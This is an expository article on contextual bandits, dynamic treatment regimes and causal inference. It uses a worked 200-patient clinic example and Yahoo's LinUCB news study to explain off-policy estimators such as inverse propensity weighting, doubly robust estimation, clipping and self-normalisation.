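# Contextual bandits, dynamic treatment regimes and causal inference for sequential decisions

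## One decision, many decisions, and the vocabulary of three fields

A contextual bandit is a decision problem in which a learner receives some information about a case, takes one action and sees only that action's result. The name comes from an older problem, the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. A dynamic treatment regime is a sequence of rules for treating one person over time, each based on that person's history so far. Machine learning researchers do most of the work on contextual bandits, and their standard examples are advertisements and news stories. Medical statisticians study treatment regimes, mainly for chronic diseases. Both groups borrow from causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effects of an intervention rather than what tends to accompany it.

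All of this work has to deal with missing outcomes. A website that shows a visitor one story records whether she clicks on it but gets no information about the stories it didn't show. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, also give a medical example, in which a clinic observes how a patient fares only on the treatment she received. A program learning to label photographs doesn't have this problem, because each photograph comes with the correct label whatever the program guesses.

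### Two hundred patients

Suppose a clinic has records on 200 patients, half with a severe form of a disease and half with a mild form. Its doctors gave some of the patients a drug.

| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Mild | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 68 (68%) |

The drug looks harmful in the bottom row, where 50% of patients recovered with it and 68% without it. Yet the recovery rate was higher with the drug by 20 percentage points among severe patients and by 10 among mild patients. We need a few definitions to explain which comparison to trust and why.

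The context, $X$, is what the clinic knows about a patient before deciding, which here is only severity. The action, $A$, is the option the clinic chooses, equal to 1 for the drug and 0 for no drug. The reward, $Y$, is the numerical result the clinic wants to maximize, equal to 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. Each patient also has two potential outcomes: $Y(1)$, the result she would have with the drug, and $Y(0)$, the result without it. The clinic can observe only one of the two, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference.

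The conditional treatment effect is the average difference between the two potential outcomes among people with the same context:

$$\tau(x)=E[\,Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x\,].$$

From the rates in the table, this effect is 20 points for severe patients and 10 for mild ones, if we treat the sample as large enough to ignore chance and assume for now that patients of equal severity are otherwise comparable. The groups are the same size, so the average treatment effect is 15 points. The propensity is the probability that an action was chosen in the data, given the context. For the drug, it is 0.8 among severe patients and 0.2 among mild ones.

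A policy is a rule that maps context to an action, or to probabilities of actions. Its value is the average reward if everyone's action followed that policy. Writing $\pi(a\mid x)$ for the probability with which the policy picks action $a$ in context $x$, the value is

$$V(\pi)=\sum_x P(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,E[\,Y(a)\mid X=x\,].$$

If the clinic gave everyone the drug, 65% would recover, the average of 40% and 90%. If it gave nobody the drug, 50% would recover. Giving the drug only to severe patients has a value of 60%. The doctors' actual practice has a value of 59%, since 118 of the 200 patients recovered.

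The average treatment effect is therefore the difference between two values, 65% minus 50%. This subtraction is the simplest link between the fields. In reinforcement learning, off-policy evaluation means estimating one policy's value from data that another policy produced. Bannon, Song and colleagues (2020) argue in *Causality and Batch Reinforcement Learning* that off-policy evaluation and treatment effect estimation are two approaches to the same problem.

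The misleading difference in the bottom row can also be split into the drug's effect on the treated patients and the difference between the two groups without the drug. Only 32% of the 100 treated patients would have recovered without the drug, because 80 of them were severe cases. The drug raised their recovery rate to 50%, a gain of 18 points. This exceeds the 15-point average because most of the treated patients came from the group the drug helps more. The untreated patients, most of them mild cases, recovered at a rate of 68%, which is 36 points above the treated group's rate without the drug. Subtracting the 18-point gain from this 36-point gap leaves the apparent deficit of 18 points.

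In causal inference, severity is called a confounder, which *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) defines as a common cause of the action and the reward. Severe illness made doctors more likely to prescribe and patients less likely to recover.

### What the records have to satisfy

The corrected figures depend on assumptions, and the 200 records cannot confirm all of them.

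Consistency means that a patient's recorded reward equals her potential outcome under the action she received. It fails if "the drug" covers several doses or preparations, because $Y(1)$ then has no single meaning. A companion assumption, no interference, is that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Wang and Tom (2025), in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, give vaccination against an infectious disease as a case where this assumption may fail, because one person's vaccine also protects the neighbours.

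Exchangeability, also called ignorability or no unmeasured confounding, means that the choice of action is unrelated to the potential outcomes, given the recorded context. In the clinic, it would hold if doctors chose between treatments for patients of the same severity for reasons unrelated to the patients' prospects. It would fail if doctors withheld the drug from severe patients with weak hearts and did not record the heart condition. Part of the 20-point advantage among severe patients would then be due to the treated patients' healthier hearts, and the table would not show this.

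Bannon and colleagues give a more everyday example. People who use a meditation app take a certain multivitamin more often than others, perhaps because the app advertises it, and the app lowers their stress. Someone who sees only data on vitamin use and stress hormones can predict stress quite well from vitamin use, but would be wrong to hand out vitamins to reduce it. The association is enough for prediction as long as it persists, but making a decision requires knowing what would happen under a different choice.

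Positivity, or overlap, means that every action a policy would take had some chance of being taken in the data. Definitions differ in strictness. Wang and Tom require every admissible treatment to have a positive probability at every history that can occur, which is enough to compare all policies. Dudík and colleagues require a positive probability only for the actions of the policy under evaluation. If the clinic's doctors had given the drug to all 100 severe patients, the records would not show how severe patients fare without it, so the 50% value of treating nobody could not be estimated. The values of treating everybody and of treating only the severe patients still could be.

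*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the assumptions the same roles. Consistency, no interference and exchangeability give observed averages a causal meaning, and positivity determines which policies can be evaluated from those averages. Where positivity fails, an analyst can sometimes fit a model and extrapolate, as Wang and Tom note, but the answer then depends on the model's form.

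With these assumptions in hand, the correction takes two steps:

$$E[Y(a)\mid X=x]=E[Y(a)\mid A=a,X=x]=E[Y\mid A=a,X=x].$$

Exchangeability justifies the first equality, because among people with the same context, those who received action $a$ are representative of everyone. Consistency justifies the second, because for those people $Y(a)$ is the recorded reward. Positivity ensures that there are such people to average over. The right-hand side contains only observed quantities, and for severe patients on the drug it is 32 out of 80. Averaging over the contexts, weighted by their share of all patients, gives the 65% and the 50%. Weighting each patient by the inverse of the propensity also gives these two numbers.

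A randomised trial secures exchangeability by design because treatment is assigned by chance. Exchangeability also holds, given the recorded state, when a reinforcement learning agent chooses every action itself from that state. This partly explains why reinforcement learning textbooks seldom state the assumption. *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics* (2022) observes that practitioners often work with unconfounded data, for instance in robotics, where the agent acts only on the available data. When the data come from human decisions, the assumption must be justified, however sophisticated the learning algorithm.

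### A translation table

*Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics* includes a glossary that matches terms across reinforcement learning, bandits and treatment regimes. The table below adds causal inference and the quantities defined above. Authors use these terms loosely and often borrow them from other fields.

| Term used here | Causal inference | Medical statistics | Reinforcement learning |
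|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Covariates | Patient history, tailoring variables | State; "context" in bandits |
| Action | Treatment, exposure | Treatment, intervention | Action; "arm" in bandits |
| Reward | Outcome | Intermediate or final outcome | Reward |
| Policy | Treatment rule | Treatment regime | Policy |
| Value | Mean potential outcome under a rule | Mean outcome under a regime | Value, expected return |
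| Propensity | Propensity score | Treatment mechanism | Action probability under the behaviour policy |
| Conditional treatment effect | Heterogeneous effect | Contrast | Difference between two action values |
| Exchangeability | Ignorability | No unmeasured confounders, sequential randomisation | Often unstated |

### Bandits, regimes and Markov decision processes

Langford and Zhang (2007), in *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, define the contextual bandit as a repeated game. In each round, nature draws a context $x$ together with rewards $(r_1,\dots,r_k)$, one for each of $k$ actions. The learner sees $x$, picks an action $a$, and then sees only $r_a$. In causal inference, the $k$ rewards are called potential outcomes, and the rule that the observed reward after choosing $a$ is $r_a$ is called consistency. The draws are independent across rounds, so an action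 does not affect the next context.

A dynamic treatment regime drops that last restriction. Wang and Tom write a regime for $K$ decisions as $d=(d_1,\dots,d_K)$. The rule $d_j$ takes all the patient's measurements up to decision $j$ and all earlier treatments, and returns a treatment. *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics* describes a weight-loss trial that includes this simple regime. Each person starts with a mobile app and has their progress checked at weeks 2, 4 and 8. They carry on unchanged while they lose at least half a pound a week on average, and otherwise they also get supportive text messages. The value of a regime is the mean final outcome if everyone followed it, and the optimal regime has the highest value.

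A patient who can receive either of two treatments at each of two decisions has four potential final outcomes, one for each treatment sequence. She also has potential intermediate measurements, because her condition at the second decision depends on the first treatment. Exchangeability must now hold at each decision, given the history up to that point, a condition called sequential exchangeability. The recorded history must cover whatever influenced each of the doctor's choices, including the results of earlier ones. Ordinary adjustment for confounders can fail when the confounders include those results.

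A Markov decision process is a sequential problem in which the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. With $s_t$ for the state, $a_t$ for the action and $r_t$ for the reward at time $t$, the condition is

$$P(s_{t+1},r_t\mid s_1,a_1,\dots,s_t,a_t)=P(s_{t+1},r_t\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Most of reinforcement learning theory assumes the Markov condition, which lets a policy ignore the past. If the dynamics are also the same at all times, the policy can use a single rule at every step. A regime for a trial with two to four stages can use the whole history. This is usually impractical in a problem with no fixed end, so researchers often assume the Markov condition there.

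In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain precisely how the three problems nest. A contextual bandit is a Markov decision process that lasts for one step. Its causal diagram lacks the arrow from the action to the next state that a Markov decision process has. A process with arbitrary dependence on the past becomes Markov if one defines the state as the entire history. In this sense, every dynamic treatment regime problem is a Markov decision process with a fixed horizon and a state that grows at each stage, and with only one stage it is a contextual bandit. Defining the state this way is exact, but Gazi and colleagues point out that such a state may be far too large to work with. Anyone who proposes a compact state for a medical problem is therefore claiming that the discarded part of the history no longer matters, and that claim needs examining.

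### Rounds are people, stages are times

Bandits and treatment regimes both unfold over time, and their notation is easy to confuse because the index $t$ may count either rounds or stages. Each round of a bandit usually involves a different person, while the stages of a treatment regime all involve the same person.

If the clinic treated its 200 patients as a contextual bandit problem, it would have 200 rounds with one decision in each. The drug given to patient 17 does not affect the severity of patient 18's disease. *DTR Bandit* (2020) uses this reasoning to justify assuming independent contexts in trials for non-infectious diseases. Patient 17's result can still change which drug the clinic chooses for patient 18. Now suppose that all 200 patients return after a month and the doctors decide again for each. The clinic then has a two-stage treatment regime, with 200 histories of two decisions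 each. A patient's condition in the second month depends partly on the first month's drug, so the choice that looks best in the first month may leave her worse placed for the second, and a bandit algorithm cannot represent that effect.

Dudík and colleagues point out that independence between rounds allows more efficient estimators in bandits than in treatment regimes, where an action changes the later states. In a regime, a hundred decisions about one patient are not a hundred independent observations.

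Bandit problems usually involve a different patient in each round, but mobile health is an exception. An app that prompts its user to take a walk may make hundreds or thousands of decisions about the same person, yet according to *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics* most methods for such apps are bandits. Their designers make the substantive assumption that each prompt affects behaviour only momentarily, which would be false if too many prompts irritated the user. When each round involves a different patient, the setting mostly justifies treating rounds as independent, but with a single user the modeller has to assume independence.

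### Stored data, live learning and exploration

Offline learning uses a fixed set of records, either to estimate the value of a given policy or to find a policy with a high value. In online learning, the learner chooses actions, observes the rewards and revises its policy as it goes. Ge and colleagues sort the literature into six settings by combining this distinction with three kinds of dependence (independent cases, Markov, full history). Work on treatment regimes has been mostly offline, since experimenting on patients is slow and ethically constrained, while mobile health has tended to use online methods.

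The 200-patient example is offline, so its analyst cannot change the propensities of 0.8 and 0.2 that resulted from the doctors' choices. An online learner sets its own propensities and can therefore guarantee positivity, but only by exploring as well as exploiting. Exploiting means taking the action that looks best on present evidence, and exploring means taking another action to improve that evidence. In a trial, each exploratory choice gives a patient a treatment that looks worse on present evidence. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) explains that identifying the best treatment correctly requires giving some patients each of the treatments, which limits how well the trial can treat its own participants.

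Regret is the measure of that cost. Over $T$ rounds it equals the total reward that the best available policy would have earned on average, minus the total that the learner earned on average. Langford and Zhang show the trade-off with a simple scheme for rewards between 0 and 1. Choose at random for the first $n$ rounds, then follow the policy that did best on those rounds. Exploration costs at most 1 per round. If the chosen policy falls short of the best one by $\varepsilon_n$ per round, total regret is at most

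$$n+(T-n)\,\varepsilon_n.$$

A small $n$ leaves $\varepsilon_n$ large in all later rounds, while a large $n$ wastes rounds on random choices. In their worst case for a finite set of policies, $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The best $n$ and the regret then both grow like $T^{2/3}$, so regret per round falls towards zero. Their Epoch-Greedy algorithm achieves the same rate without requiring $T$ in advance by alternating single random choices with runs of exploitation.

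An older example shows how much even crude learning can gain. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, imagined two coins of unknown bias and a payment of one dollar for each head. A player who picks a coin at random and keeps it regardless of the results can lose up to 50 cents per toss on average compared with someone who knows the better coin. A player who keeps a coin after heads and switches after tails loses at most 17.2 cents per toss in the long run. Robbins also gave a rule whose average loss goes to zero. The player tosses each coin at certain fixed times, which become increasingly rare, and otherwise tosses the coin with the better record. Because the scheduled tosses never stop, an unlucky start cannot make the player abandon the better coin permanently.

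### A short history

The bandit problem began in medicine. In 1933 William R. Thompson considered two treatments with unknown success rates and computed the probability, given the results so far, that one was better than the other. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) credits him with proposing that the next patient receive a treatment with exactly that probability, the method now known as Thompson sampling. The statistician Don Berry, however, recalls in the interview *Celebrating 70* (2012) that Thompson wanted the probability to guide the assignment but "didn't quite say" that it should be the chance of assignment. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) describes the proposal as apparently the first adaptive trial design of any kind. Robbins gave the problem its general mathematical form in 1952. Research on treatment regimes began separately with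 James Robins (not the Robbins of the bandit problem), who in 1986 published a method for estimating the effects of treatments that change over time. In 2003 Susan Murphy published what *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics* calls the first semiparametric method (one that models only part of the process behind the data) for estimating an optimal regime, and Robins added two more approaches in 2004.

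Langford and Zhang defined the contextual bandit in 2007 with web advertising in mind. Their definition included potential outcomes but did not use the term. Dudík and colleagues made the connection explicit in 2014. They wrote that a patient's current characteristics correspond to a context, a treatment to an action, and a regime to a policy, and that research on regimes using observational records corresponds to the offline bandit. They also took an estimator that Murphy, Mark van der Laan and Robins had published for treatment regimes in 2001, reduced it to a single decision, and applied it to the kind of data that websites log.

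## News recommendation: judging a new rule from logged choices

In 2009 a panel on Yahoo's front page featured one news story with a large picture. Human editors refreshed a small pool of stories every hour, and software chose which one to feature for each visitor. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treated this choice as a contextual bandit. The visitor's characteristics were the context, the featured story was the action, and the reward was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The value of a policy is then its click-through rate, the share of visits that lead to a click.

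In May 2009, Yahoo set aside a random sample of visits and featured a story picked at random from the pool on each. Li and colleagues tuned their algorithms on 4.7 million events from one day of this traffic and evaluated them on about 36 million from a later week. With $K$ stories in the pool, every story had a propensity of exactly $1/K$ for every visitor.

Yahoo had more than 1,000 facts about each visitor, including gender, age band, location and past use of its sites. Li and colleagues reduced these to six numbers. They used older click data to find five clusters of visitors with similar tastes, then recorded each visitor's closeness to each cluster, plus a constant 1.

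### How LinUCB chooses a story

The LinUCB algorithm assumes that a story's chance of a click is a linear function of the context $x$. For each story $a$ it stores a matrix $A_a$, which starts as the identity matrix, and a vector $b_a$, which starts at zero. Each visit then goes as follows.

1. Read the visitor's context $x$.
2. For every story, estimate the coefficients $\hat\theta_a=A_a^{-1}b_a$.
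3. Give every story the score
$$\hat\theta_a^{\top}x+\alpha\sqrt{x^{\top}A_a^{-1}x}.$$
4. Show the story with the highest score and record the reward $r$.
5. For that story only, add $xx^{\top}$ to $A_a$ and $r\,x$ to $b_a$.

The first part of the score is the click rate predicted by ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls coefficients towards zero. The second part measures how uncertain the prediction is, and it shrinks as more visitors like this one see the story. The sum is an upper confidence bound, an optimistic but plausible guess at the click rate. The constant $\alpha$ sets how optimistic the guess is.

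Suppose the context is only the constant 1. After $n$ showings and $c$ clicks, a story's score is $c/(n+1)+\alpha/\sqrt{n+1}$. With $\alpha=0.2$, an established story with 500 clicks in 9,999 showings scores $0.05+0.002=0.052$. A newer story with 4 clicks in 99 showings scores $0.04+0.02=0.06$, so LinUCB shows the newer one although its estimated click rate is lower. If the newer story is worse, further showings will shrink its bonus until the older story scores higher again. The simpler $\epsilon$-greedy method shows a random story in a fixed fraction of visits and the apparent best in the rest, so a story with a well-established low click rate gets as many exploratory showings as a new one.

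Li and colleagues also tried a version of LinUCB that shares some coefficients across all stories, so that clicks on one story inform predictions about another. The table gives click rates relative to choosing stories at random. "Learning" traffic is the small share of visits on which an algorithm explores, and "deployment" traffic is the rest, where the site shows the story with the highest current estimated click rate.

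| Algorithm | Uses context | Deployment | Learning | Deployment, with 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$-greedy | No | 1.596 | 1.326 | 1.234 |
| Upper confidence bound | No | 1.594 | 1.569 | 1.354 |
| $\epsilon$-greedy, separate model per story | Yes | 1.769 | 1.309 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB, separate model per story | Yes | 1.795 | 1.647 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, some shared coefficients | Yes | 1.730 | 1.663 | 1.482 |

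The paper's main result is a 12.5% gain in clicks, from 1.596 to 1.795. Most of the gain came from using the context, since $\epsilon$-greedy with the same six numbers gained 10.8%. A policy that knew every story's overall click rate in advance but ignored the visitor reached only 1.615. The confidence bonus mattered more on learning traffic and when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, the version with shared coefficients beat plain $\epsilon$-greedy by 20%.

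### Replaying a random log

Li and colleagues computed these figures from the random log, without running LinUCB on live visitors. They used a method called replay, which *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) analyses in detail.

Replay goes through the log in order. At each event, the evaluator gives the algorithm the visitor's context and lets it pick a story. If the pick matches the story the visitor saw, the evaluator counts the event and tells the algorithm whether the visitor clicked so that it can update. Otherwise, the evaluator skips the event. The estimate is the number of clicks per counted event.

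Replay is unbiased because the logged stories were chosen uniformly at random. The algorithm's choice matches the logged story with probability $1/K$, regardless of the story, the visitor or the history. The matched visits are therefore a fair sample of visitors and their responses. By induction, any sequence of contexts, choices and clicks is as likely under replay as on live traffic, provided visits are independent. If the log instead came from a site that mostly showed sports stories to sports fans, an algorithm that showed sports to everybody would match the log mainly on visits by fans, and its click rate would look too high.

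The drawback of replay is that it needs a lot of data. With $K$ stories available, it takes on average $KT$ logged events to simulate $T$ visits. A second Yahoo dataset, from November 2009, has about 40 million events with about 20 stories available at a time, which leaves roughly 2 million matches. For a fixed policy with value $g$ and a log of $L$ events, the error of the replay estimate is on the order of $\sqrt{Kg/L}$.

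No such guarantee covers every learning algorithm. Li and colleagues give a counterexample with two actions, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. The algorithm uses a random bit in its first context to choose one action permanently. Its expected reward is 0.5 per round, but any single run yields either 1 or 0 in every round, however long it lasts. Replay is still unbiased here, but an accurate estimate requires averaging over many runs. Estimates for real algorithms varied less. Over 100 random half-samples of one day's log, the standard deviation of the estimate was about 2.4% of its mean for $\epsilon$-greedy and below 1.5% for LinUCB.

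Yahoo also ran several policies live, so the replayed click rates could be compared with live ones. For a serving policy that used one best story at a time, the two rates were close on each of ten days, once the researchers counted consecutive views of the same story by one person as a single visit. They made this adjustment because visitors who had already seen a story seemed less likely to click on it, which breaks the assumption that visits are independent.

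Comparing learning algorithms was harder because editors sometimes forced a story onto the page and the log did not record it. Li and colleagues divided each algorithm's replay estimate by its live click rate and checked whether the ratio was the same for different algorithms on the same day. For two simple algorithms over 16 days, the ratios lay along a line with a slope of 1.019. For a simple algorithm and a fully personalised one over 18 days, the slope was 1.113. They attributed the difference to business rules and to system faults such as delays in updating the model. The 11.3% discrepancy is close to the 12.5% gain reported for LinUCB, so the gain on live traffic could have differed noticeably from the replayed one.

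### Three estimators of a policy's value

Replay suits a log of uniformly random actions, which few organisations have. Three other estimators work for a fixed policy $\pi$ and any log with sufficient overlap. Each of the log's $n$ records contains a context $x_i$, an action $a_i$ and a reward $r_i$.

The simplest approach is to fit an outcome model $\hat r(x,a)$, a prediction of the reward for each context and action, and to average its predictions for the actions that the policy would take:

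$$\hat V_{\text{model}}=\frac1n\sum_{i}\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a).$$

Dudík and colleagues call this the direct method. Its weakness is that analysts usually fit the model without regard to $\pi$, so the model may be accurate for actions common in the log but poor for those the new policy prefers.

Inverse propensity weighting needs no outcome model. With $\hat p(a\mid x)$ for the known or estimated propensity,

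$$\hat V_{\text{weight}}=\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat p(a_i\mid x_i)}.$$

A record counts for more if its action is common under the new policy and rare in the log. The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model and uses the weights to correct its mistakes:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

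For the policy "treat everyone" in the clinic with 200 patients, weighting the 32 severe and 18 mild patients who recovered on the drug gives $(32/0.8+18/0.2)/200=0.65$, the correct value. An outcome model that wrongly predicts a recovery probability of 0.5 for every patient gives 0.50. The doubly robust estimator corrects this by comparing recoveries among treated patients with the model's predictions. The model predicted 40 recoveries among the 80 treated severe patients, 8 too many, and 10 among the 20 treated mild patients, 8 too few. The correction is $(-8/0.8+8/0.2)/200=0.15$, which brings the estimate back to 0.65.

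To see why this works in general, take a single context and an action that the policy would choose. Let $r^*$ be the true mean reward, $\Delta=\hat r-r^*$ the model's error, $p$ the true propensity and $\hat p$ the one used. The action appears in the log with probability $p$ and carries a factor of $1/\hat p$, so the expected doubly robust term is

$$\hat r+\frac{p}{\hat p}(r^*-\hat r)=r^*+\Big(1-\frac{p}{\hat p}\Big)\Delta.$$

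The bias is the average of the last term over the contexts and the policy's actions. It is zero if the model is right ($\Delta=0$) or if the propensities are right ($p/\hat p=1$). If both are slightly wrong, it is a product of two small numbers. The next table applies the formulas to the clinic. Each pair of numbers lists the value for severe patients first, then the value for mild patients.

| Model's predictions | Propensities used | Outcome model | Weighting | Doubly robust |
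|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 (wrong) | 0.8, 0.2 (right) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.4, 0.9 (right) | 0.5, 0.5 (wrong) | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.45, 0.95 (slightly wrong) | 0.75, 0.25 (slightly wrong) | 0.70 | 0.573 | 0.653 |
| 0.5, 0.5 (wrong) | 0.5, 0.5 (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the third row, the outcome model is off by 5 percentage points and weighting by almost 8, while the doubly robust estimate is off by a third of a point. The last row shows that the doubly robust estimator doesn't protect against error when both the outcome model and the weights are badly wrong.

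In this argument, the outcome model is fixed before the evaluation data arrive. Analysts can arrange this by cross-fitting, which means fitting the model on one part of the records, evaluating on the other, then swapping the parts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists cross-fitting among the conditions for a valid confidence interval, along with adequate overlap and a product of the two errors that shrinks fast enough as the data grow.

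When the propensities are known exactly, weighting is unbiased, but the outcome model still helps by reducing variance. The mismatch between the policy and the log adds variance to both estimators. For a policy that always picks one action per context, the added variance is the average of $\frac{1-p}{p}\,r^{*2}$ for weighting and of $\frac{1-p}{p}\,\Delta^2$ for the doubly robust estimator. The model therefore reduces variance if its errors are smaller than the rewards, a condition that is easy to meet. In repeated samples of 200 patients from the clinic, weighting would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Adding the crude model that predicts 0.5 for everybody would cut that to about 6, and the correct model to slightly less than 5.

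### What the experiments found

Testing these estimators requires data for which the policy's true value is known. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, made such data from nine public classification datasets, in which every example has a correct label. They trained a classifier on half of each dataset, treated it as the policy, and took its error rate on the other half as the true value. They then hid the labels of that second half, guessed one label at random for each example and revealed only whether the guess was right. They used each estimator to estimate the classifier's error rate from this partial record, 500 times per dataset.

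The linear outcome model was badly biased, with errors between 6 and 28 percentage points. Weighting and doubly robust estimation had almost no bias, as expected with known propensities, so they differed mainly in variance. On the dataset with the most classes, the 26 letters of the alphabet, the root mean squared error was 0.049 for weighting and 0.030 for doubly robust estimation. Doubly robust estimation did better on seven of the nine datasets, tied on one and was slightly worse on another (0.016 against 0.015). The abstract's claim that it "uniformly improves" on existing techniques is therefore a little too strong for evaluation. The claim does hold for training new classifiers from the partial records, where doubly robust estimates led to lower error than plain weighting on all nine datasets.

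A second experiment used 3.9 million browser identifiers from a web portal, with a true average of 23.8 visits each. The researchers drew samples that favoured some kinds of users, with known probabilities, and tried to recover the average. On average, the doubly robust estimator had 13.6% lower error than weighting, and its advantage was largest in small samples.

Both experiments simulated the logging. In 2014 Dudík and colleagues added a test on a real log of 1.2 million search queries, where the action was the type of result in first place (web link, news or film information). They estimated the value of the search engine's own logging policy, so they could check the estimates against its actual average reward. With that average scaled to 1, weighting gave 0.995, the doubly robust estimator 0.974 and the outcome model 1.213. The standard deviation across ten test sets was about 0.04 for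 the first two and 0.01 for the outcome model, whose estimates therefore varied least but were 21% too high on average. The doubly robust estimate was slightly too low, which Dudík and colleagues thought was probably because the recorded propensities were imperfect. Its variance was also hardly lower than that of weighting, presumably because the outcome model was poor.

The same paper combined doubly robust estimation with replay to evaluate policies that learn. Dudík and colleagues tested this on a classifier that kept learning over 300 rounds, using a log drawn from 32,000 Reuters news articles. Because the log was non-uniform, standard replay discarded so many events that it could build only one complete 300-round run. They also used the discarded events, through the doubly robust formula, and accepted events somewhat more often than strict unbiasedness allows. Together, these changes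 halved the root mean squared error, from 0.018 to 0.009. Relaxing the acceptance rule much further raised the error to 0.095, almost all of it from bias.

### Where the propensities come from

The doubly robust formula is older than its use on websites, and Dudík and colleagues trace its form to a 1976 paper on survey estimation. For treatment regimes, Murphy, van der Laan and Robins (2001), in *Marginal mean models for dynamic regimes*, weighted each person by a product of ratios, one per decision. With a single decision, the product is one ratio, $w_i$ above. Statisticians also call the doubly robust approach augmented inverse probability weighting, as Sun, Ertefaie and colleagues (2020) do in *Improved Doubly Robust Estimation in Marginal Mean Models for Dynamic Regimes*.

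In the setting that Murphy and her co-authors studied, people with the most severe problems generally received the most treatment. The treatment rules called for some of this selection, but the rest came from the judgment of staff, and nobody had written down the probabilities behind that judgment. Yahoo's engineers did not have this problem, because they had chosen the probability with which their software drew each story.

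On a website with accurate logs, the propensities are right by construction, so even a crude outcome model doesn't bias the doubly robust estimator, and the model is there to reduce variance. In medicine, the analyst has to estimate both the propensities and the outcome model from the same records, so double robustness is valuable because only one of the two has to be right. If exchangeability fails, as with the clinic's unrecorded heart conditions, all three estimators would be biased even if both models fit the records perfectly.

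Some web systems resemble the clinic more than the Yahoo experiment because they do not log the probability of the final choice. *Beyond IPS* (2026) considers advertising systems of this kind, which narrow down the candidate ads in several stages. It trains a classifier to distinguish logged impressions from those the new policies would favour, then converts the classifier's output into weights. In simulations with moderate overlap, where the effective sample size was 20% to 40% of the nominal size, the weights reduced the error in estimated value by 4 to 8 percentage points compared with an unweighted model.

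### Keeping large weights under control

Propensities can be tiny even when they are known. The Open Bandit Dataset, a public log from an online recommendation system, contains 12.4 million impressions that a bandit algorithm chose. *Clipped or Unclipped?* (2026) used them to train a click predictor for a policy that recommends at random. The largest weight was 12,500, and the effective sample fraction was 0.16%, which means the 12.4 million impressions were about as informative as 20,000 equally weighted ones.

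Clipping, the bluntest remedy, replaces every weight above a threshold $M$ with $M$, which lowers variance but introduces bias. In the clinic, the weights for "treat everyone" are 1.25 for treated severe patients and 5 for treated mild ones. Clipping at 4 lowers the standard error from about 10 points to 8, but the estimate drops from 0.65 to 0.56, so the total error grows. When rewards cannot be negative, clipping always lowers the estimate, and the drop is largest for policies that differ most from the log. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes how a search for the best policy using clipped estimates can end at the logging policy itself, even when that policy performs badly. The thesis favours formulas that shrink large weights smoothly.

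Clipping also does little when the weights are already modest. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested it on logs in which no weight could exceed 50, and the median change in error was zero at every threshold. A related method, Switch-DR, uses only the outcome model wherever a weight exceeds a cutoff. Its tuning procedure set that cutoff above the largest weight in 95% of cases, which made it equivalent to ordinary doubly robust estimation. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) chooses the cutoff separately for each policy being evaluated, by minimising an upper bound on the mean squared error.

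Self-normalising divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If the sample contains a few huge weights, they inflate both the numerator and the denominator of the self-normalised estimate. For a uniform log and a fixed policy that picks one action per context, this estimate is the same as replay, since matching events have weight $K$ and all others have weight 0. It has a small bias that disappears as the data grow. In simulated rankings of 14 items in *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026), self-normalising cut the variance of a weighting estimator from 314 to 6.5, while its squared bias rose from 1 to 4. It also cut the mean squared error of a doubly robust estimator from 128 to 6.6.

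Another option is to subtract a constant $\beta$ from every reward before weighting and add it back afterwards:

$$\hat V_\beta=\beta+\frac1n\sum_i w_i(r_i-\beta).$$

This is doubly robust estimation with a model that predicts $\beta$ for everybody, and reinforcement learning researchers will recognise the baseline that they subtract from returns in policy-gradient methods. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved that in large samples self-normalising is equivalent to setting $\beta$ to the policy's own value. The constant with the lowest variance is generally a different one, namely

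$$\beta^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,wr)}{\operatorname{Var}(w)}.$$

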